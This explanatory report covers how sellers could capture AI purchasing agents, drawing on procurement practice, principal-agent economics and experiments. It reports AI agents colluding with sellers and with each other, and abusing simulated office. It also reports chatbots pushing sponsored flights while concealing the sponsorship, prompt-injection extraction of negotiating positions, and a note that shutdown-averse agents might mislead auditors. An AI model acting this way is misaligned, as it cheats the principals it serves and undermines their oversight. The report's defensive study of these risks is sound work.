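# Safeguards against sellers capturing AI purchasing agents

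## How AI agents buy, and what it means for one to be captured

Procurement is buying goods and services for an organisation from outside suppliers. Hospitals procure scanners and surgical gloves, supermarkets procure stock, and armies procure staff to run a missile range. The people who do this work spend someone else's money, and suppliers have long had reason to win them over. Organisations have begun to hand parts of the work to software built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A purchasing agent is an AI system that negotiates, evaluates offers or awards contracts for an organisation or person, called the principal. A seller agent bids or negotiates for a supplier.

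Sellers now have reason to influence a buyer's software, just as they have had reason to bribe or flatter the buyer's staff. The harm this can do depends on which parts of a purchase the software handles and how much it decides without a person.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase of any size has six steps. The buyer writes a specification, calls for offers, negotiates, evaluates the offers against stated criteria, awards the contract and, over the following months or years, agrees changes to it. GCA (2022), the bid-evaluation guide of the UK's Government Commercial Agency, sets out the later steps for public bodies. Private companies follow a looser version of the process.

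The specification states what the buyer needs and what a supplier must show to qualify. Whoever writes it can decide the winner before bidding opens, for instance by demanding a certificate that only one firm holds. At this stage, AI is mostly used to check drafts. The trading centre in Guangzhou, which hosts public tenders, runs draft tender documents through 137 automated checks for clauses that shut out competitors or are tailored to one bidder. *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (陈, 2026) reports that the centre has checked 4,100 projects this way, with an accuracy that the centre itself puts at 95%. Under China's national plan of February 2026, AI would also help define the technical and commercial requirements, according to RTP's *China apresenta roteiro para integrar inteligência artificial nas contratações públicas*. In companies, the equivalent step is an internal purchase request. Pactum (2026),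 a vendor of negotiating software, announced an agent that compares such requests with approved price lists and preferred suppliers, then decides whether to negotiate before other agents contact a seller.

Next the buyer calls for offers, and suppliers answer. Both sides use software for this. Under the Chinese plan, AI helps bidders prepare their offers and check their paperwork, while the shipping company Maersk has used an agent to obtain freight quotes where it had none. A purchasing agent may therefore spend much of its time reading text that another model wrote.

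Companies have given agents the most freedom in negotiation. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three degrees of autonomy, based on more than six years of research inside large companies. An assisted system drafts terms and flags risks, and a person negotiates. A semi-autonomous system can accept clauses the company has approved in advance, or move a price within set limits, while people make the critical decisions. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have negotiated maintenance and operations contracts this way, and at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. A fully autonomous system handles the whole negotiation. Walmart uses one to agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Public tenders leave less room for negotiation, since under the GCA guide a bidder may clarify an unclear offer in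 writing but may not improve it in doing so.

Vendors tend to describe more autonomy than their customers do. Pactum's *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work* lists the grocery group Ahold Delhaize USA as "executing routine supplier negotiations autonomously", but the group's own director, quoted on the same page, says it has "begun piloting AI-supported negotiations with select suppliers". The customer's wording is the safer guide, and it fits the finding in *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) that professionals use the first such tools for non-critical purchases. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, however, 鲍 reports Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the purchasing-software company Lio, as saying that customers start by approving every round of a negotiation and later let the agent handle purchases of tens or even hundreds of thousands of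 dollars alone.

In the evaluation procedure that GCA describes, several evaluators separately score each bid on price and quality against the published criteria, never against the other bids. A moderator who took no part in the scoring then checks for thin reasons, uneven attention and scores that do not match their justification, and brings the evaluators to a consensus. AI has entered evaluation quickly, above all in China. In August 2026 Inner Mongolia Power Group, a state-owned utility, announced that it had used an AI system on a batch of technical-upgrade purchases. *内蒙古首家区属国企实现AI智能辅助评标* (杨, 2026) reports that the system reads and scores every bid before experts recheck the result, which cut their manual reading by at least 60%. In the Chinese city of Hefei, a system analysed an elevator tender in 15 minutes, where five experts would typically have needed three and a half hours, and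 the human panel then approved its findings unanimously.

People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* reports a 91.17% rate of unanimous adoption by experts across 657 cases in Hefei. The rate could be high because the system is accurate or because reviewers have stopped reading closely, so it is hard to know what such approval is worth.

In the United States the practice is less visible. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. In National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026), lawyers warn that evaluators may be summarising proposals, comparing bidders and drafting findings with tools that the call for offers never mentioned. One case reached the Court of Federal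 Claims in 2026, after the Army awarded a contract of about 450 million dollars for support services at White Sands Missile Range and the losing bidder, Trax, sued. During the procurement an Army analyst had tried out an AI platform on three live proposals. The government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the AI reports and found it unusable, but later declarations showed that the other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, once the court had the reports, it found that several passages of the official evaluation of a third bidder matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence.

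The award is the decision to give the contract to a particular supplier. British public buyers must then tell the losers why they lost and wait out a ten-day standstill, during which a loser can ask for a review. Most public systems reserve the award decision for people. The US acquisition rules require the deciding official to exercise "independent judgment", as National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* points out, and under the Chinese plan AI conclusions do not replace the judgement of those responsible. Even so, the trend is clearly towards a larger role for AI. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's planning agency describing the aim as "AI-led review with human assistance". Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to tackle corruption, as *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of corruption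 among AI agents, notes. At Walmart, the agent agrees terms without human approval, so negotiating and committing the company happen in one step.

Contract changes come last and get the least attention. A supplier that bid low can recover the difference later through price rises, extensions and extras. Some agents already watch for renewal dates and draft the new contract for a person to send, and others adjust prices within limits. Keil gives the example of a supplier who asks for 10% more because oil has gone up by 10%. Lio's system shows the human negotiator that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part, so a fair increase would be about 4%. (Thirty per cent of 10% is 3%, so either Keil rounded up or the system counts something else.) An agent that accepted the full 10% would cost its principal money long after anyone had stopped checking the award.

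### Capture and its four routes

Capture occurs when a purchasing agent, or a system that checks it, serves a seller's interest at the principal's expense. The definition does not require intent, partly because intent is so hard to establish in software that a principal who had to prove it before acting would seldom act. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) observes that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

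When sellers capture a human buyer, they usually do it with a bribe. Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, took hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of tender review committees, and a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years in prison, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Software can be captured in four ways, only some of which resemble bribery.

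A side deal is the closest thing to capture. The purchasing agent and the seller agent settle into an arrangement that suits them both but harms the principal. For example, the purchasing agent might waive a delivery record while the seller agent accepts terms quickly, which makes the purchasing agent look efficient. They can do this without being told to. In one experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without the required log, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents.

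A seller, or the seller's software, can manipulate a purchasing agent without its cooperation by feeding it words that change its behaviour. The best-known technique is prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a message or document so that the AI system reading it obeys the text instead of its owner. A research team led from MIT ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that people from over 40 countries had entered in a contest. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), one of the high performers, an agent called "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to trick its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. If a buyer's agent reveals the highest price it may pay, the buyer will probably pay close to that price.

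An unintended preference is harder to see because it can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products share, which can have biases from its training. One is self-preference, the tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. A supplier who happens to draft its bid with the same model that scores it would have an advantage that neither side knew about. Once suppliers learn of the bias, they can exploit it deliberately, which moves it closer to manipulation.

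The most old-fashioned way to capture an agent is to control its configuration. The person who sets the weights of the award criteria, the list of approved suppliers, the price limits and the agent's standing instructions may be an employee, a consultant or the software vendor, and may have an interest in who wins. The agent then follows those settings on every purchase, and its reasoning looks sound because the bias was already in the settings. Feng's bidders had to pay off committee members, whereas a bidder facing an automated evaluation might need to pay off only the one administrator who can edit the criteria.

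### Capture, collusion among sellers, and error

Sellers can also cheat a buyer whose agent is loyal. In bid-rigging, suppliers agree among themselves who will win and at what price, and the others submit offers designed to lose. The purchasing agent picks the best offer, but all the offers are bad. Software may reach a similar outcome without any agreement, since AI pricing agents in markets with few sellers can drift towards prices above the competitive level. Evidence of bid-rigging can be found in the bids themselves. In a Hefei sewer project, for example, the AI found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent offers. Evidence of capture is found in how the buyer's side treated the offers. Both can occur together, when a captured agent lets rigged bids through.

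The term "collusion" has no settled meaning here. *Agentic Copyright* records a wider use of "AI collusion" for any cooperation between AI agents that works against the aims of society or the law, which would include a side deal between buyer and seller. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) treats pooled orders from a common supplier as neutral and reserves "collusion" for coordination that raises retail prices at the customers' expense.

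Capture also differs from plain error. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reported Trax's allegation that the Army's AI had hallucinated, or produced plausible falsehoods, and that an invented weakness in Trax's bid might have tipped the contract to a rival whose price was 29.4 million dollars higher. The court was not persuaded because Trax had identified no actual mistake that it could trace to AI. Even if Trax had done so, an invented weakness would be only an error unless something made such inventions affect one seller's rivals more than other sellers. In practice, capture consistently favours a particular seller or kind of seller, while random mistakes hurt different suppliers at different times. A single award will therefore rarely show which has occurred, so a principal has to look at many awards together or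 find the cause directly. An unintended preference is a borderline case because it is a mistake that always favours the same kind of seller. It counts as capture under the definition, which seems right, since the principal loses the same money.

### An invented hospital group

Suppose a hospital group's purchasing agent makes 2,000 awards a year, averaging 40,000 euros each, for a total of 80 million euros. If capture affects 3% of them, or 60 awards, and the group overpays by 4,000 euros on each, it loses 240,000 euros a year. These numbers are made up for illustration, and the actual rate of capture could be far lower or far higher.

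The problem could go unnoticed because each overcharge is a tenth of an average award, which could pass for an expensive supplier or a bad month, and the total is 0.3% of what the group spends. The group does not know which 60 awards to look at. Purchases of this size also get little human attention. Keil says that before agents, large companies did not bother to negotiate anything under 50,000 dollars, and concludes that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk, because it beats not negotiating. That holds for an agent that only haggles over a price the buyer would otherwise have paid. The hospital's agent also chooses the supplier, so it can leave the group worse off than if a clerk had paid the right supplier's list price.

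To guard against capture, the hospital group can run its purchasing agent on a different foundation model from the one its sellers use. It can also apply separation of duties, so that no single person or agent negotiates, scores and changes the settings. It can keep a full log of every purchase and have a checker model, a second AI from another developer, review the negotiation or the award. Statistical screens can flag suspicious prices and patterns of awards for investigation, and auditors can fully review a random sample of awards. Older remedies for human corruption include barring dishonest suppliers from future contracts and rewarding whistleblowers, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how such remedies translate to AI.

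## When siding with the seller pays

A principal deciding how much to spend on these safeguards needs some idea of what makes capture worthwhile. Economists have studied this question since at least the 1970s, with human officials in mind. Their answer fits side deals and bribed administrators fairly well, but it is little help with manipulation or unintended preferences, where nobody pays the purchasing agent.

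### A supervisor with something to hide

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, described organisations with three levels. The principal at the top wants work done but cannot watch it. Someone at the bottom does the work. Between them sits a supervisor, whose job is to find out what the principal cannot see and report it. Tirole's examples include a government, its defence department and a defence contractor, and also a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. When the hospital group buys through software, the group is the principal, the purchasing agent is the supervisor and the seller is the party under supervision. (Tirole calls that last party "the agent", a usage best avoided here.)

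In the paper's main illustration, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones. The factory owner knows only what the engineer reports. If the owner could monitor every payment between the engineer and the worker, honest reports would be cheap. The owner would pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying earned nothing, and would cut the worker's pay when the engineer reported faults.

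Secret payments ruin this arrangement. The worker loses money for every fault the engineer reports, so the worker will give the engineer some of that money to hide faults, and the engineer now gains by lying. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner has no other sign of quality, the reports become worthless and the owner would not hire an engineer. Tirole did not think this was the general case. An owner who later observes something related to quality can tie the engineer's pay to it.

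A later version by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole is closer to a price negotiation. As *The microeconomics of corruption* (Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo, 2016) explains it, a firm has either high or low costs, and a low-cost firm can pretend to have high ones and keep the difference. A supervising agency sometimes finds proof of the low costs, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm will pay to have the proof hidden, so the principal must pay the agency a bonus whenever it hands proof over.

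The principal's bonus for honesty has to match the largest bribe the firm could afford. If the firm would give up to 4,000 euros for silence, a bonus of 1,000 will not keep the supervisor honest, because the firm can offer more. *Corruption-free scheme of entering into contract* (2018) sets the minimum payment at what the firm could have offered, less transaction costs. Hiding a bribe costs money, so the supervisor would receive less than the firm spends.

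A supervisor can favour a seller in a tender without hiding any document. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) considers an official who runs an auction on price and quality and can favour one bidder by skewing the quality scores or shifting the weights. A purchasing agent that scores bids has the same power. It can conceal its honest opinion of a bid, and this is harder to detect than a missing invoice.

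### Adding the chance of being caught

Suppose a seller asks 44,000 euros for a contract but would accept 40,000, and the purchasing agent has found evidence of the lower price. If the agent keeps quiet, the seller gains S, here 4,000 euros, so it will pay at most S for the agent's silence. Some of that payment is lost to disguise, delay or middlemen. If k is the share that reaches the agent, the agent can receive at most kS.

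Against this the agent weighs two things. By keeping quiet it forgoes w, the reward for an honest report. It also runs a chance q of detection, which brings a penalty F, so silence costs it qF on average. Silence does not pay, and the principal has deterred capture, when

kS ≤ w + qF.

Suppose half of any side payment is lost (k = 0.5), honesty earns no reward (w = 0), and the chance of detection is 2.5%. The bribe is then worth at most 0.5 × 4,000 = 2,000 euros to the agent. The expected penalty must be at least as large, so the penalty F for each detected award must be at least 2,000 / 0.025 = 80,000 euros. That is twenty times the seller's gain and twice the value of an average contract, because only one captured award in 40 is detected.

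Burguet and colleagues give a condition of the same form from a 1995 model by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, in which a firm pays an inspector not to report its pollution. A firm that is caught in that model also loses its gain. If the hospital could likewise recover its 4,000 euros from every seller it caught, the required penalty would drop only to 78,000 euros.

The hospital could pay for honesty instead. With no penalty, w would have to be 2,000 euros. If the hospital could not tell which awards would tempt the agent and paid that amount on every one, it would spend 4 million euros a year to prevent a loss of 240,000. Paying only when the agent produces evidence against a seller would cost about 120,000 euros for the 60 awards in question. However, *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that rewards for reporting violations reduce bribery but also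 give enforcers a reason to frame the innocent. The risk seems worse with language models, which can easily produce a plausible accusation.

Tirole's original model implies that a principal should always prevent corruption. Burguet and colleagues note that this does not hold under several more realistic assumptions, for instance when the principal does not know how corruptible a particular supervisor is. Tolerating some bribery may then be cheaper than preventing it. The hospital would certainly tolerate it, since prevention would cost 4 million euros and the bribery 240,000.

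There is decent evidence that the basic logic holds for people. *Corruption in developing countries*, a review of the evidence, finds that corruption responds to standard economic incentives, though anti-corruption policies often become less effective as officials find other ways to profit. Whether any of this carries over to software depends on what the symbols stand for when the supervisor has no salary, savings or career.

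### What a seller could pay software with

S needs the least reinterpretation, since sellers are still firms that want money. A principal can also reduce S. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole found that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups stand to gain. The hospital could do this by capping the value of contracts its agent may award alone.

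The symbol k is harder to apply to an AI agent, because software usually has no bank account. But Tirole already expected most hidden transfers between people to be non-monetary. A side payment to an AI agent would be anything a seller can provide that makes the agent more likely to favour that seller in return. At least three things could qualify, each depending on a different feature of the agent's design.

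Future deals are the most familiar reward for siding with a seller. No court will enforce a bribe, so either party can take the favour and give nothing back. Burguet and colleagues explain that repeated dealing can solve this problem, because a cheat loses the profits from later bribes. Tirole inferred that long relationships help coalitions hold together, and saw using consulting firms and moving civil servants between posts as a response. An AI agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones cannot recall who owes it a favour, so a promise of future business should be worth little to it. The promise may be worth more if the agent keeps notes on suppliers or its developer retrains it on the results of past negotiations.

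A seller could also reward the agent by raising its performance score. Suppose the hospital rates its agent by the discount it wins from the seller's first quote. A seller who would accept 40,000 euros opens at 50,000, a price it never expected to get, and lets the agent bargain it down to 44,000. The agent's record shows a saving of 12%, but the hospital has paid 4,000 euros more than the seller would have accepted.

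This breaks an assumption in the condition. A cash bribe costs the giver at least as much as the taker receives, so k cannot exceed one. A flattering score may cost the seller nothing, so neither S nor k limits how much of it the seller can hand over. (If the agent simply fails to notice that the first quote was inflated, this is manipulation and no longer a side deal. From outside the two would look much the same.)

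In a reciprocal concession, the purchasing agent gives way on something the hospital cares about but rarely checks, and the seller gives way on something the agent has instructions to obtain. For example, the agent might waive a delivery record in exchange for a quick signature. Both concessions happen in one negotiation, so neither side has to trust the other. The arrangement also doesn't require memory or a badly chosen score that the seller can inflate without giving anything up. Corrupt trades are hard to define because ordinary negotiation also consists of trading concessions, but the test is whether the hospital would have agreed to the trade.

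The value of 0.5 for k is therefore a placeholder. Even for human supervisors, k is unlikely to be constant. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, shows the cost of colluding varying with the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision. For software, it would vary with memory, scoring and the range of terms the agent may trade. The principal controls all three, whereas it does not control a human buyer's private life.

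Tirole's model also suggests a way to remove the agent's reward for siding with the seller. Hidden transfers do no harm when the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears the whole financial result, leaving the principal with a fixed sum. For software, the equivalent would be a score based on the full cost and quality of what the agent buys. A seller could then raise the score only by giving the hospital a better deal. But the hospital won't know the full cost and quality until the contract ends, so it will be tempted to score the agent on the discount instead.

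### Who feels a reward or a penalty

For a language model, the nearest thing to w is the reward signal in training, a number that developers use to make some responses more likely and others less so. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way against an AI opponent, rewarding them for protecting the principal's information and resisting misleading claims. Training cut the share of responses that leaked information by 31 to 44 percentage points in single-turn exchanges and raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by up to 29 points. Training can therefore make an agent somewhat more loyal. Unlike a bonus, however, the reward is applied before the purchase, and the agent collects nothing afterwards. The experiment also rewarded resistance to leaks and manipulation rather than refusal of a favourable trade.

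A principal can write a promised reward or threatened penalty into the agent's instructions. This may well change the agent's behaviour, but only as any other instruction would. The condition applies only to an agent that weighs amounts, and there is no reason to expect that doubling the stated fine would double its effect.

Penalties are limited more severely by the offender's wealth, which Polinsky and Shavell assume a fine cannot exceed. Many human buyers could not pay a fine of 80,000 euros, and a purchasing agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay any fine. Its operator can shut it down, retrain it or replace it, which may prevent the next captured award. But these steps deter the agent only if it already takes the prospect of them into account when it chooses. An agent built to avoid shutdown in this way would also have a reason to mislead its auditors, and for the hospital that risk seems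 to outweigh the deterrence.

The penalty F must therefore fall on people and firms. The seller is the obvious target but would need a larger penalty. It must cancel the seller's full gain of 4,000 euros, with no reduction for the value lost in passing on a bribe. At a detection rate of 2.5%, the penalty would be 160,000 euros per detected award, four times the value of the contract. Few buyers could collect that much through an ordinary contract claim, though losing several years of future business might hurt a seller as much. The firm that supplies the purchasing agent also responds to penalties and, unlike the agent, can change the design.

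Tirole's model best fits the person who controls the settings, because here a human takes the bribe. If one administrator's edit steers all 60 captured awards to a single seller, S rises to 240,000 euros a year and the edit is worth up to 120,000 euros to the administrator. Detection also becomes more likely. If each award has a separate 2.5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed during the year is about 78%, and a penalty of roughly 154,000 euros would be enough to deter the edit. This assumes that investigators trace the exposed award back to the edit. Dismissal and prison also count towards F, and neither depends on the administrator's savings. Dividing the supervisor's task would also help, because the seller would have more people to pay.

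### Capture without a bribe

Even among human officials, economists have found forms of capture that the condition misses. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, modelled a regulator whom the government pays just enough to cover an expensive study of a firm's costs. The firm offers the regulator a free but less accurate study of its own. The regulator passes it on and keeps the money, and the government cannot tell where the study came from or how good it is. The regulator saves work and the firm keeps more profit, although neither has paid or promised the other anything.

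In one of their examples, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, relied in 1974 on industry consultants' estimate that its vinyl chloride rule would cost companies $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. A purchasing agent could similarly rely on a seller by copying its comparison table instead of looking up rival prices, especially if the agent's operator limits its time on each purchase. The seller pays no bribe, so kS is zero and the agent counts as safe under the condition.

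Manipulation bypasses the agent's incentives. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes counterparties who probe an agent, pressure it, flatter it or invent urgency to extract information or concessions that its principal never authorised. An agent that gives in has not weighed a bribe against a penalty, so raising w or F for the agent changes nothing. A more capable model may not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues found that general capability did not guarantee loyalty, and that untrained models both leaked exploitable information and absorbed manipulative claims. A penalty can still deter the seller. A seller who can manipulate an agent for free can gain the full 4,000 euros, so the penalty needed to deter the seller is again 160,000 euros per detected award, provided someone can show that the manipulation was deliberate.

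Fines may not deter anyone when the agent's preference is unintended, because the winning seller and the agent's developer may both be unaware of it. The hospital still loses the same 4,000 euros per award, and a larger fine would not have prevented the loss.

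## What experiments show about AI agents favouring the other side

Economic theory predicts that a supervisor will side with a seller who can offer something the supervisor values. Researchers have run a fair number of related experiments on AI agents since 2025, but most test something slightly different: agents abusing public office, sellers exploiting a shopping agent's weaknesses, or rivals in a game forming secret alliances. Each covers part of the hospital group's problem, but few include the central part, a seller making an offer to the buyer's agent.

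### Corruption in simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, published in March 2026, Vedanta and Kumaraguru gave each agent the role of an institution, such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament, with its own objectives and powers. A game-master program passed messages between the agents and worked out the results of their actions, without introducing any corrupt events of its own.

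The researchers compared three authority structures. The "communist" template concentrated power in an executive and a planning authority. The "socialist" template had an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and bodies representing labour. The "federal" template separated the executive, the legislature and the courts. The labels refer to simulation settings, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

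A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether 28,112 transcript segments showed any of 14 kinds of misconduct, including bribery and procurement collusion. The main unit of analysis was the run, meaning one complete simulation. A run counted as corrupt if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious case of bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or another core abuse.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
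|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that authority structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is corrupt in every run. The exception is Qwen3.5-4B, which produced severe corruption in all 30 runs, whatever the structure. They attribute this to the model's capability. But the larger Qwen3.5-9B produced severe corruption in only half its runs under the socialist template, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

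The claim about structure is also weaker than it sounds. GPT-5-mini and Claude both had their lowest rate under the socialist template, but GPT-5-mini did worst under the communist template and Claude did worst under the federal one, even though the federal template had separate branches and an audit office. It is hard to say which feature of the socialist template helped, or whether any would help a purchasing department.

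Each cell of the table is based on only 8 to 12 runs. Where Claude's observed rate was zero, its true rate could be as high as 31%, and where it was 60%, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If an agent misbehaved in 3% of runs, the rate of capture assumed for the hospital, a test of ten runs would detect it only about one time in four.

The AI judge's errors add further uncertainty. Human annotators checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, while the judge flagged 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. That inference is reasonable for segments but doubtful for runs, because runs averaged about 156 segments each and one false finding can make a whole run count as corrupt. The researchers used a stricter threshold when counting runs, but the human check covered only the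 judge's basic yes-or-no verdict.

The paper also says that light safeguards reduce the risk in some settings, but it says the runs comparing agents with and without a charter forbidding bribes have not yet been done. Developers have since released newer versions to replace the GPT, Claude and Qwen models in the table. The study is decent evidence that agents with authority can abuse it without an outside attacker. It doesn't show how often a seller could win such an agent over, because no seller was trying to.

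### Exploiting an agent that means no harm

A seller may not need the agent's cooperation if the agent has predictable weaknesses. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and a shopping agent that picks one. The platform and the sellers never communicated with each other. The platform learned by trial and error how far to let sellers' payments decide the ranking, and the sellers learned how much to pay and how aggressively to word their descriptions.

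The shopping agent was a formula rather than a live language model. It scored each product on quality and price, then added points for a high position in the list, a platform badge, persuasive wording and the presence of a decoy (an unattractive option that makes another look better). Affonso based the size of these biases on tests of real models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. In one of those tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

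Consumers did best when the platform ranked by quality, and in that case the sellers' efforts helped consumers. Better sellers earned higher margins, so they could spend more on promotion, and the agent chose good products more often. The consumers' gain, measured as quality minus price, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned and fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, compared with the 17.4% expected from adding the two effects.

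The extra harm arises because ranking and wording reinforce each other. The platform decides which products appear in the positions where wording sways the agent most. When sellers can buy a high position regardless of quality, persuasive wording helps bad products too. The lowest-quality seller then won 18.6% of sales, compared with 5.5% when products were ranked by quality.

Affonso found joint harm in all 100 repetitions. However, the simulation's formula assumes that wording counts for more in prominent positions, so some of the extra harm is built in. Position bias caused most of the harm, with a 29.4% loss on its own, and it may be easier to reduce than the simulation suggests. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected shopping agents' final choices mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through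 a problem before answering.

Agents that reason more can still be swayed by nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three providers and found the agents highly susceptible. Deliberation mainly changed which nudges worked. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, also found that presentation shifts the choices of leading models.

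In Affonso's simulation, sellers' persuasion helped consumers even when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and did serious harm only when payments determined it entirely. I would not rely on that exact threshold, since it comes from a formula. But a hospital that orders the offers itself, at random or by its own criteria, at least denies the platform control of the ranking, its most powerful tool.

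### Agents whose operator has a favourite

Capture through configuration is easier to test, because researchers can write the biased instruction themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and told them that the company running the service wanted to favour certain airlines. They worded this as a suggestion and left the decision to the model. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing almost twice as much.

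Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. The models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy (64% against 49% on average). A model that seldom favours the sponsor may still fail to tell the customer when it does. Claude Opus 4.5 left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 89%.

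I think these models were loyal only to the company that deployed them. This matters for procurement because a hospital that rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor is in the customer's position if the vendor also takes money from suppliers.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Newer versions have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the exact rates are dated. The remedy also requires that the buyer can add its own instruction, so it is little help if the person who secretly added the preference also controls what the buyer's staff may ask.

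### Collusion between sellers or players

More of the experiments are about agents on the same side of a market, or players in a game, that cooperate against everyone else. In the market experiments, this is collusion among sellers rather than capture, because an agent that keeps prices high is serving the seller it works for.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five seller agents and five buyer agents trade metal over 30 rounds. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90.

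| Condition, with GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers cannot message each other | $87.71 |
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 |
| Messages, and a warning of regulatory oversight | $86.24 |
| Messages, and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure together | $96.16 |

The effect of messaging is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the effect of pressure is much clearer. Prices rose by almost six dollars when a message purporting to be from the chief executive said that management was tracking sellers' prices and would decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. Under this pressure, a warning that the sellers would lose their licence for colluding made hardly any difference.

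This bears on purchasing agents because they have targets too. The prospect of an audit may not restrain an agent under heavy pressure to report savings. That is an inference from experiments on sellers, which Agrawal and colleagues ran with models that have long been superseded, GPT-4.1 and, in one comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The choice of model also mattered, since the Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers.

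In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, Tai (2026) used a setting closer to public procurement, in which two firms repeatedly bid for a contract and the lowest bid won. The bidders were Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that record how profitable each action was and increasingly choose the profitable ones. They could not use language or communicate. On a scale where the competitive bid was about 0.17 and the maximum was 1, their final bids averaged around 0.6 over 100 repetitions.

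The firms seem to have learned to keep prices up by making undercutting unattractive. In one run, when a firm undercut its rival's bid, the rival bid very low in the next round. Adding a third firm lowered the average bid to about 0.33.

The algorithms needed up to 100,000 auctions to reach that result. At the hospital's 2,000 awards a year, 100,000 auctions would take 50 years, even if the same two firms bid on everything. Tai notes that more advanced algorithms may learn faster. Still, this looks less urgent for the hospital than anything that works in a single negotiation.

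*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) comes closer to testing bribery, because its agents received an offer. In two games, an agent could accept or refuse a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or a set of private hints for the pair. The offer explicitly described the tool as unfair to the other players. The tool worked only if a chosen partner also agreed.

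Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused, and both often accepted the same tools when the offer no longer described them as unfair. Without that description, Claude accepted the private channel in every trial and the hints in about half. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%.

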